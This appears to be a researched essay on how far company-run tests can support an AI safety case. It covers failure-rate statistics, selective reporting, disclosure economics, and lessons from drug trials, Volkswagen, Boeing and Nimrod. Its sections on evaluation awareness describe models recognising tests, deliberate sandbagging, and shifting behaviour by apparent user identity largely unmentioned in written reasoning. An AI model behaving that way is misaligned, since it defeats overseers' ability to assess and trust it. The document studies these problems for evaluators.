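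A few tests without a failure quickly lower the chance of failure that a cautious reviewer should assume, because a system that fails all the time would not have passed them. The table gives that chance for the next use. The "no prior view" column comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely. The other columns give worst cases from Bishop and colleagues, for experts with different degrees of confidence that the rate is below 0.05%.

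| Clean tests | No prior view | 90% confident | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

An expert who starts out 99% confident in the original statement needs only 50 clean tests to reach a rate of 0.057%, while a reviewer with no prior view needs about 1,700. But no number of clean tests takes the expert below 0.05%, the rate in that statement, unless the expert also thinks the system might be perfect. If the same expert gives perfection a 50% chance, 1,000 clean tests lower the rate to about 0.019%.

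That last step may suit a short, simple program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to justify for a language model. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect self-driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults, and a chat model that must handle any sentence a user can type is no easier to perfect. Even 90% confidence needs supporting evidence, and the company might point to hazardous material that it removed from the training data or to what its researchers know about how the model produces its answers. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to draw on decisions made throughout development, and this calculation gives a statistical reason for doing so. Without that evidence, the figures in the "no prior view" column apply.

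### Why AI tests fit these formulas badly

All these results assume that testers are as likely to pick each test case as it is to occur in real use, and that the scoring is perfect. Neither assumption holds for most AI safety tests.

Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so a low failure rate offers little reassurance if failures are easy to find. Suppose the chat company meets its objective exactly, so that one dangerous request in 10,000 gets a usable answer. Someone who sends 10,000 varied dangerous requests then has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can reuse the wording that worked or pass it on. Testers can instead attack the model themselves and measure how much effort a success takes, but their results then don't give a failure rate. Anthropic makes this point about the frequency estimates from one of its own audits, because it deliberately searched for interesting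 failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

The system also keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, which only another long run without failures would rule out. Once the chat company retrains the model to fix a weakness, its 2,000 results apply to an earlier version.

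Changes to a model's tools and instructions can matter as much as changes to the model itself. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first result was therefore far below the limit of the model's ability.

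Nobody can run the real test for a biological weapon, so testers use a stand-in. Barnett and Thiergart write in a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), that a stand-in works only if success at it is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If an attacker could complete the dangerous task another way, a model's failure at the stand-in doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. For example, a model could refuse all 2,000 of the chat company's requests and still help a user who assembles an answer from harmless-looking pieces.

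Medical reviewers have a similar rule for trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, tidy dilemmas or exam-style questions. Even if everyone at the company is honest, a model that notices these clues might refuse dangerous requests more often than it would in use, or score below its ability on a test of dangerous skills. Researchers call the second behaviour sandbagging when the model does it deliberately.

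Statistically, this is the worst case of the template problem. If all three million prompts share the clues that a model reacts to, the company has run no tests of how the model behaves without them.

Some testing methods add clues that the model is being tested. Researchers often write part of a conversation and present it to the model as its own earlier words to see what it does next. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited such text. They warn that a model that notices and acts on this could undermine the validity of these studies.

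Barnett and Thiergart discuss two countermeasures. Testers can train a copy of the model on correct solutions, which may reveal a hidden skill, but only where humans have solutions to provide. They can also stage a situation that gives the model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. If the model tries to do harm, they have learned something important, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

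*user awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit lab Transluce in August 2026, examines a related behaviour, in which a model reacts to the person who seems to be using it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool that can place the user's email address in the text the model reads. They supplied 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 unknown people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 members of the general public. Each task used the same items, about 100 of them, for every identity, so that only the apparent user changed. The model had to predict its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

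The average effects were small but statistically clear. With well-known people in AI, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of ten. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points. On borderline requests, the model gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often than it gave the general public, and gave Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry, such help 13 points less often. Outright refusals hardly changed on average. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment and think the behaviour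 is almost certainly an accident of training.

They then compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. In 22 of the models her name lowered confidence, and in 16 the drop was statistically significant. Newer models didn't consistently react more or less strongly, but most mentioned the user less. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. A reviewer who looks for this behaviour in written reasoning would therefore miss most of it in several leading models. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

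The study doesn't show that any model hid a dangerous ability. It mostly measured self-reports and matters of judgement, and the researchers scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, which excluded several with clearer right answers. Testers also can't simply correct for the shift, because the people with the largest effects differed between models, and Askell ranked 45th on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

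Even so, the effect sizes matter for a company whose own staff run its tests, perhaps from company accounts. The 8-point change in helpfulness is more than fifty times the 0.15% bound that 2,000 clean tests can support. That change was measured on borderline requests, far milder than the chat company's, and the effect may disappear on dangerous ones. But if even a tenth of it carried over, it would still be larger than the sampling error given by the rule of three.

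Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt replied that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. The chat company could use such samples to check whether its model behaves the same way with customers as it did with testers. But it could collect them only after release, and they would probably contain few requests from people trying to build weapons.

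### Would a badly behaved model have passed too?

A sceptic can accept every number in the safety case and still ask whether a badly behaved model would have produced the same results. The answer depends on how the model misbehaves. A model that gives dangerous help at random in 1% of cases would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of passing 2,000 independent tests, so a clean run is very strong evidence against that kind of failure. But a clean run is almost no evidence against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because such a model would pass three million tests as easily as 2,000.

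Companies have a good reply to this for one kind of claim, that the model lacks a dangerous ability, whatever it might be inclined to do. Suppose the chat company removes the refusal training from a copy of its model, trains the copy further in biology, and gives it web search and expert help. Suppose the copy still fails at steps that any graduate student finds routine. A badly behaved model could produce this result only by hiding elementary skills throughout training designed to bring them out. An attacker who has only the public product, with its refusals and filter, is unlikely to do better than the company did with the copy.

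Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic. They think tests can show what a model can do but never the upper limit of its abilities, because nobody can tell whether the testers have drawn out everything it can do. This seems too strong as a general rule, since nobody worries that a model unable to write a coherent paragraph could do expert virology. They allow that tests may, in principle, be enough to assess misuse of an existing model if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. That condition may be realistic for amateur attackers, but they doubt it is for a state. It also fails if someone steals the model's weights, since the thief can then do everything the testers did.

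The margin must be wide enough to allow for how much better tools and methods could improve the score. In the hacking example, they raised it fourteenfold at the first attempt. A model that scores 5% where an attacker would need 70% therefore doesn't have a safe margin, unless the 5% already reflects the testers' best efforts. The failed task must also be one that the attacker cannot avoid, and the claim covers only the version and tools that the company tested. Stronger models tend to narrow the margin, so a company may no longer be able to make this argument for its next release.

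The argument is even weaker for a model that might act on its own, because it could use abilities that no human tester knew how to draw out.

The chat company hasn't yet claimed that its model is unable to help. Its 2,000 clean results are refusals and other unhelpful answers from a model trained to be cautious, and a model that refuses may still be able to help. To show that it can't, the company would have to remove that caution and test again.

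## How does doubt about motive change the weight of the same tests?

A dangerous model that recognises tests can pass any number of them, so its passes are weak evidence of safety. Doubt about the company's motives raises a similar problem. If the company reports that the chat model passed 2,000 tests, the weight of that report depends on how likely the company would be to make it if the model were dangerous.

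The likelihood ratio measures the weight of test evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. The reviewer multiplies the odds that the system is safe by this ratio. A reviewer who starts at even odds and receives evidence with a ratio of 4 ends at 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### When the company reports only its best run

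Suppose an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 uses and a safe one fails once in 100,000. The unsafe system has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and the safe one has a 99% chance. A clean run is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the system is safe, which raises a reviewer's confidence that it is safe from 50% to 73%.

Now suppose the developer makes ten independent runs on the same system and reports only the best. If the system is unsafe, the chance that all ten runs contain a failure is only about 1% (0.632¹⁰), so the developer has a clean run to report about 99% of the time. If the system is safe, the developer almost always has one. The ratio falls to about 1.01, so the clean run is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

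If the developer had disclosed ten clean runs, the ratio would have been about 20,000. Even nine clean runs and one bad one would favour "safe" by about 117 to 1. A developer with a good system therefore loses much of the weight of its evidence if reviewers suspect it of choosing its results. But if two of the ten runs were bad, the full results would slightly favour "unsafe", and a developer that nobody suspected would gain by leaving out the bad runs.

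Reviewers rarely know how many times the developer ran a test. A reviewer who thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely should give the clean result a ratio of about 1.5. For the chat company, a clean set of 2,000 requests favours a model that fails once in 10,000 requests over one that fails once in 1,000 by about 6 to 1. If the company picked that set as the best of five, the ratio drops to just under 2 to 1.

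### Why more tests don't cure distrust

The misreporting probability, q, is the chance that the company would report an unsafe system as having passed, whether through selection, error or deceit.

Suppose the company always gives a safe system a clean report. An unsafe system that fails each test with probability p can get one in two ways. Either the company misreports, with probability q, or it reports honestly and the system passes all n tests by luck, with probability (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio of a clean report is then

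1 / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ].

As n grows, the luck term shrinks towards zero but q does not change, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 5%, the limit is 20, and a reviewer who starts at even odds can reach a probability of at most 20/21, or about 95%. The table shows how quickly the ratio approaches its limit when the unsafe system fails once in 1,000 uses.

| Clean tests reported | Ratio if q is zero | Ratio if q is 5% | Confidence in safety if q is 5% |
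|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 10 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | just under 20 | 95% |
| 100,000 | over 10⁴³ | 20 | 95% |

Distrust makes little difference for the first few thousand tests. After 10,000, running ten times as many would gain the company nothing, but halving q would double the limit. A reviewer who starts at even odds needs q to be about 1% or lower to reach 99% confidence. One who starts only 10% confident that the system is safe can't get past 69% while q is 5%.

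This result assumes, among other things, that q is the same however dangerous the system is. But a company might be willing to hide that a model slightly exceeds its limit, and not that it answers every dangerous request. If q is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, a clean report can count at most 10 to 1 against the first and up to 1,000 to 1 against the second.

Another assumption is that extra tests do not change q. A larger test programme may involve more staff and leave more records, which makes misreporting harder, though an automated run of another 90,000 prompts may need no extra staff. The formula also treats the report as a bare "pass". Complete transcripts are harder to fake, so the reviewer should use a lower q for a company that provides them.

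The assumption that a safe system always gets a clean report matters most when test runs are very long. The safe system in the example still fails once in 100,000 uses, so an honest company would eventually have failures to report. If a dishonest company always reports a clean run and q is 5%, the ratio is about 18 after 10,000 tests reported as clean, 8 after 100,000, and 1 after a million. A safe system would fail about ten times in a million tests on average, so a perfect record that long points to misreporting and gives no information about safety.

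### Witnesses who agree too well

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in police identity parades. In their example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume a 1% chance that the parade is biased, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses. Further agreement makes a biased parade more likely, and after ten unanimous witnesses the probability of guilt is below 60%.

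They suggest that an old rule of Jewish law, acquitting a defendant whom all the judges condemned, had a sound statistical basis. Another of their examples has the same algebra as the 1/q limit. Cryptographers check whether a number is prime by repeating a test that catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. After k repetitions, the chance of wrongly accepting a non-prime should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But if a memory fault with probability f makes the computer accept every number, that chance can't fall below f, however large k is.

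A perfect score from the chat company is therefore suspicious only where an honest tester would expect some failures. A model that exactly meets the objective of one failure in 10,000 has an 82% chance of passing all 2,000 tests, so its clean run is not suspicious. The filter result is easier to believe because it includes three misses in 100, which a company that was inventing results or discarding bad ones might well have left out.

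In the philosophy of science, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) gives a more general model of partly reliable sources. An instrument is fully reliable with probability r and otherwise gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. If what it measures settles whether the system is safe, one positive report has a likelihood ratio of [r + a(1 − r)] / [a(1 − r)]. For a company that would report a pass regardless, a is 1 and the ratio becomes 1/(1 − r), which is the 1/q limit again with q equal to 1 − r. When a is below 1, an unreliable source will probably give a negative report at some point, so a long series of positive reports gradually restores trust in the source, but this can't happen with a company that never reports bad news.

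In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reported pass can also lower confidence in safety. Suppose a safe system passes a demanding test 40% of the time and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. The reviewer gives the company an even chance of being reliable, and an unreliable company would report a pass 90% of the time. One reported pass then raises confidence in safety from 50% to about 57%. A second pass, on a different test of the same difficulty, lowers it to about 54%, because two passes on such hard tests are more likely to come from an unreliable company than a reliable one.

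They also found that, contrary to the usual advice, two matching reports from one source can be worth more than one report from each of two independent sources, because consistency makes the single source look more reliable. This can't happen with repeats of the same test if an unreliable source would report a pass more than half the time. A developer with a stake in the result, if unreliable, would probably report passes that often, so a second laboratory's result is worth more than the developer's own repeat.

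Bovens and Hartmann concede that few real instruments are either perfect or random. A motivated developer is more like a biased source. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that modelling unreliable sources as biased restores the case for varied evidence, at least when sources are either wholly independent or wholly dependent. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that unreliable sources provide no relevant information in either model. A real company's tests probably provide some even when the company slants them, which is a reason to give its evidence less weight rather than none.

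### What a reviewer can infer from silence

Besides judging what the company chose to report, the reviewer can hold omissions against it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that buyers who assume the worst of silence can force a seller to disclose everything. Suppose models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each company knows its own model's score. If the reviewer assumes a silent company has an average score of 50, every company with a higher score will disclose it. The companies that are still silent now average 25, so those above 25 disclose as well, and this continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain from disclosure.

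This unravelling depends on four strong conditions: companies can't lie about their scores, disclosure is free, both sides interpret the results in the same way, and the reviewer knows that the company has a score to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still keep quiet about information when disclosing it would move the share price without harming the business. He argued that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

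Even a little of this uncertainty lets companies withhold many poor results. If half of the companies in the example have run the test and the reviewer can't tell which half, those that score below about 41 will stay silent, and the reviewer will have to treat silence as a score of 41. If 90% have run it, the cut-off falls to 24, and if 99% have, it falls to 9.

Most reviewers of AI safety cases are in the position Dye described. If the chat company's case doesn't mention long conversations, the company may never have tested them, or it may have tested them and disliked the results. Assuming the worst would be unfair to a company that hadn't run the test, though the reviewer could still rightly say that the case has a gap. A reviewer can treat a missing result as a bad one only if they know which tests the company ran or was obliged to run.

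A company with bad results can also plausibly explain its silence by citing the security reasons for keeping test questions confidential. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that reporting practices varied considerably. It suggests that security concerns may discourage developers from including examples.

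A developer's failure to report a test is harder to excuse when the test would have been easy to run. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence in favour of a claim can make the claim less probable if stronger evidence would have been easy to get. Psychologists had observed people reacting to weak evidence this way and treated it as a mistake. The chat company could translate its 2,000 requests into ten languages in an afternoon. If it instead submits a long argument based only on the English results, the reviewer has some reason to suspect that the translated ones were worse.

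### Selective reporting in AI

The best-documented example is from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions there and published a score only for the version they chose. They counted ten private versions from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including Meta's versions on the site's vision leaderboard. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

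They also tried the strategy themselves. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the site's operator, disputed how much this matters. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain fades to zero as new users vote on the released model. It said the much larger gains in the researchers' simulation came from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It also said that any company may test private versions and that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to label the released model's score provisional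 until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

LMArena's criticism of the simulation is fair, and 11 points is a modest gain. The margin of error is a weaker defence, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that random variation. New votes correct the released model's score, but a safety case isn't corrected this way unless someone outside the company repeats the tests. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena had skipped the main issue in its first reply, which was that companies could quietly drop their other scores.

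Choosing between versions of a model weakens the test evidence less than choosing between runs of the same version. If ten versions really differ and the company releases the one that passed 1,000 tests, the failures of the other nine concern different models, and the clean run keeps its ratio of 2.7. If the versions are very similar, their failures are also evidence about the released model, and the reviewer needs to see them.

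The Llama 4 release also involved a substitution. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. It acknowledges that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove.

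Selection can happen without any such intention. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks, and reran their tests with many plausible instructions. Most of the models' published scores were above their median scores across these instructions. A developer may simply have reported the instruction that worked best during development. The incentive is reversed on a test of dangerous skills, so a team under pressure to launch might settle too early for an instruction that draws out little ability.

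Other findings from 2026 show that outsiders could seldom detect the problem. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers often can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. The omissions were worst in developers' own reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, included any third-party evaluation.

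Developers also choose which subjects to report on. Nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). AI News notes that most entries in the report's table of these benchmarks are empty and that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. Developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Readers can't tell from an empty entry whether a company hid a bad result or ran private safety tests instead, as many do.

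Some evidence counts against the idea that published scores are grossly inflated across the industry. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading labs had published scores with ten on which they had not. If labs were training for the tests they publicise, or publishing only their best results, models should look more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

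Almost all of this evidence concerns capability scores, which companies use to sell their models. None of these studies measures how often a developer would report a dangerous model as safe, so they don't provide a value for q. But they make it hard to defend a value close to zero when a company alone decides what to publish.

### Does distrust prove too much?

A company could object that this reasoning would discredit nearly all industrial testing. Drug makers and engine builders also test their own products, and a reviewer could always suspect them of lying. On this view, the 1/q limit lets a reviewer's suspicion decide the outcome, because a hostile reviewer who sets q at 50% can never give a clean report a ratio above 2.

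Even with this limit, a ratio of 20 is strong evidence for most purposes. It falls short only when the required confidence is very high or the starting odds are poor. The reviewer should also justify the chosen q, just as the company should justify its claims. A reviewer who sets q at 50% is claiming that the company would pass off half of its dangerous models as safe, and should be able to point to something in the company's record or incentives that supports this.

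Several pressures lower q, including concern for reputation. If a company that releases models every few months is caught misleading people, they will discount its next report. This pressure is strongest where outsiders can check the company's claims themselves, as they could when they compared Meta's public model with its leaderboard entry. It is weaker for a failed biology test, which might never come to light unless someone misused the model.

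Whistleblowers are a stronger check on lies that need many participants. Suppose twenty employees know about a falsified result and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it before the reviewer decides. The chance that nobody reports it is only about 12%, so a q of 30% would fall below 4%. If only two people know which test sets the company left out, and each has the same 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that neither does is 81%. Selective reporting needs fewer participants than falsification, and each of them can more easily believe that nothing improper happened.

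Liability should also discourage misreporting, but a regulator can't assume that a larger penalty will by itself bring more results into the open. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), Dye modeled sellers who must pay damages for withholding what they know, and found that higher damages or a greater chance of detection can make them disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. Fines under the American state laws go to the state, not the reviewer, so the effect may not apply there.

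A reviewer who doubts everything favourable in a safety case can still give full weight to the failures the developer reports. In the earlier example, a run of 1,000 tests contains a failure 63% of the time if the system is unsafe and 1% of the time if it is safe, so an honest report of a failure is about 64 times as likely to come from the unsafe system. If the developer hides nine out of ten bad runs, whichever system it has, both probabilities shrink tenfold and the ratio stays the same.

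This holds only if the admission is against the company's interest. A company may admit a small fault to make the rest of its case more believable, or advertise a dangerous ability because it impresses customers and investors. In the chat example, an admission that the model sometimes gives usable help with a weapon would delay the launch, so the reviewer can accept it. An admission that the filter missed three of 100 planted answers does the company little harm, so it is weaker evidence of the company's candour.

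## What happened when other industries relied on the maker's own evidence?

We don't know how likely AI companies are to misreport. Medicine has come close to measuring something similar, because American drug companies must give the regulator results that, for many years, they could leave out of medical journals.

### Drug trials in the journals and in the regulator's files

Drug companies run most of the trials that support their own products. In the United States, a company must file a trial plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new drug to patients. The plan names the main outcome the trial will measure, and the company must later submit the results, good or bad. FDA statisticians reanalyse the data, and inspectors compare some hospitals' records with what the company submitted. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had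 inspected only about 1% of trial sites in the first half of the 2000s.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total. They compared the FDA's verdict on each trial, taken from the agency's files, with what doctors could read in the journals.

| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
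|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

According to the published articles, 94% of the antidepressant trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA put the figure at 51%. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. In the 11 articles that presented an unfavourable trial as a success, the methods appeared to depart from the original plan, for example by promoting an outcome other than the main one. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the unpublished evidence companies had held back and how much journals had rejected. When they pooled the FDA's data, each drug still worked better than a placebo.

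A safety reviewer needs a likelihood ratio, and these figures give a rough one. Successful trials were published as successes 97% of the time and unsuccessful ones 31% of the time, so a positive article had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, however many patients the trial had enrolled. The 31% isn't a misreporting probability for dangerous products, since an unsuccessful trial doesn't show that a drug is useless or harmful. But it came from a respectable industry whose regulator held the true results, so a q well above zero is hard to dismiss as paranoid.

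The FDA was much harder to mislead than journal readers. It knew which trials the companies had started and what each was designed to measure, so a company couldn't hide a bad result by acting as if it had never run the trial. Journal readers gained some of the same protection later. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that companies had not publicly registered at the outset, and in 2007 Congress required companies to register most trials and post their results. A 2022 study by Turner and others found that just under half of the negative trials of four newer antidepressants had appeared in journals as negative, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. Other changes in medical publishing may have contributed to the improvement.

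Registering trials doesn't remove every advantage a company gets from running its own. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, pooled 75 studies comparing company-sponsored drug and device research with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The results on side effects were too uncertain to show a difference. Yet sponsored trials did as well as the others on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received the drug.

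The bias must therefore come from something these checks don't cover. A company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival drug, or it might fund trials of drugs likely to succeed, which would be innocent. Likewise, an auditor of the chat company could confirm that staff ran and scored all 2,000 tests properly but miss that they had written requests the model was likely to refuse.

### Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

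Carmakers in the United States test their own vehicles for pollution and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. Carmakers and the EPA both run the cars on rollers through published driving cycles. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected when a test was under way from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015.

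The EPA would get a clean result every time it repeated the official test, and so would an independent laboratory using the same cycle, because the car detected that cycle whoever ran it.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads in California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work expecting American diesels to be clean.

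For about a year after the road measurements, Volkswagen attributed the results to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software change that barely helped. According to the EPA's notice, the company admitted what it had done only when it became clear that the EPA and California's regulator would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The road measurements gave the regulators grounds for doubt, but they got an answer because they had the power to withhold certification. Under most current AI laws, a developer in the same position could keep selling its product while offering explanations.

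About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software. Within days, the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they might not expect. Europe began to require road tests for new models in September 2017, at first allowing emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A European Parliament inquiry found that regulators had known for at least a decade that diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and that none had looked for such software.

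Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests. A language model could learn to behave better under test without anyone intending it, so a reviewer could infer less from a clean record and honest staff about a chat model than about a car. Road testing is also harder to copy for chat models, because testers can measure a car's emissions on any drive, but ordinary conversations rarely include a request for help with a weapon.

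### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers to do part of its certification work. Under its current scheme, it authorises some of a company's employees to check on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with its rules. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

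In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote from about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor and did not classify it as critical to safety, a classification that would have drawn closer attention from the FAA. Records from 2013 show that Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, partly to avoid extra certification work. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

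Boeing also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, but one of its own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA, and the committee staff concede that no rule required it to. In 2016 another of the authorised employees raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems that later caused the crashes, but those concerns didn't reach the FAA either.

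The scheme thus put knowledgeable people in the right place, but it should not have left them answerable to Boeing. A statement from the same committee (2020) cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure from management. FAA managers had also sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, and in a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of those who responded thought the FAA delegated too much.

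FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an expert committee credited the delegation system with contributing to the safest aviation network in the world and warned against dismantling it. The safety record of American airlines over the previous two decades supports that view, since manufacturers supplied much of the evidence for the airlines' aircraft. But that record also reflects trained pilots, maintenance rules and public accident investigations, which catch some of what certification misses, so it can't show how much delegation contributed.

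Congress continued to let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but changed the terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assigns them advisers from its own staff. It may not delegate work on new critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against them.

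The ten-second result is comparable to the chat company's missing test sets. Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had followed the regulations, and the committee staff took this as proof that the regulations were at fault. A duty to disclose adverse results would have helped more here than extra tests, because Boeing already had the important result.

### The Nimrod's safety case

Unlike these three industries, the Royal Air Force used a safety case in the British sense, and the case failed badly. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, most probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot air duct, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

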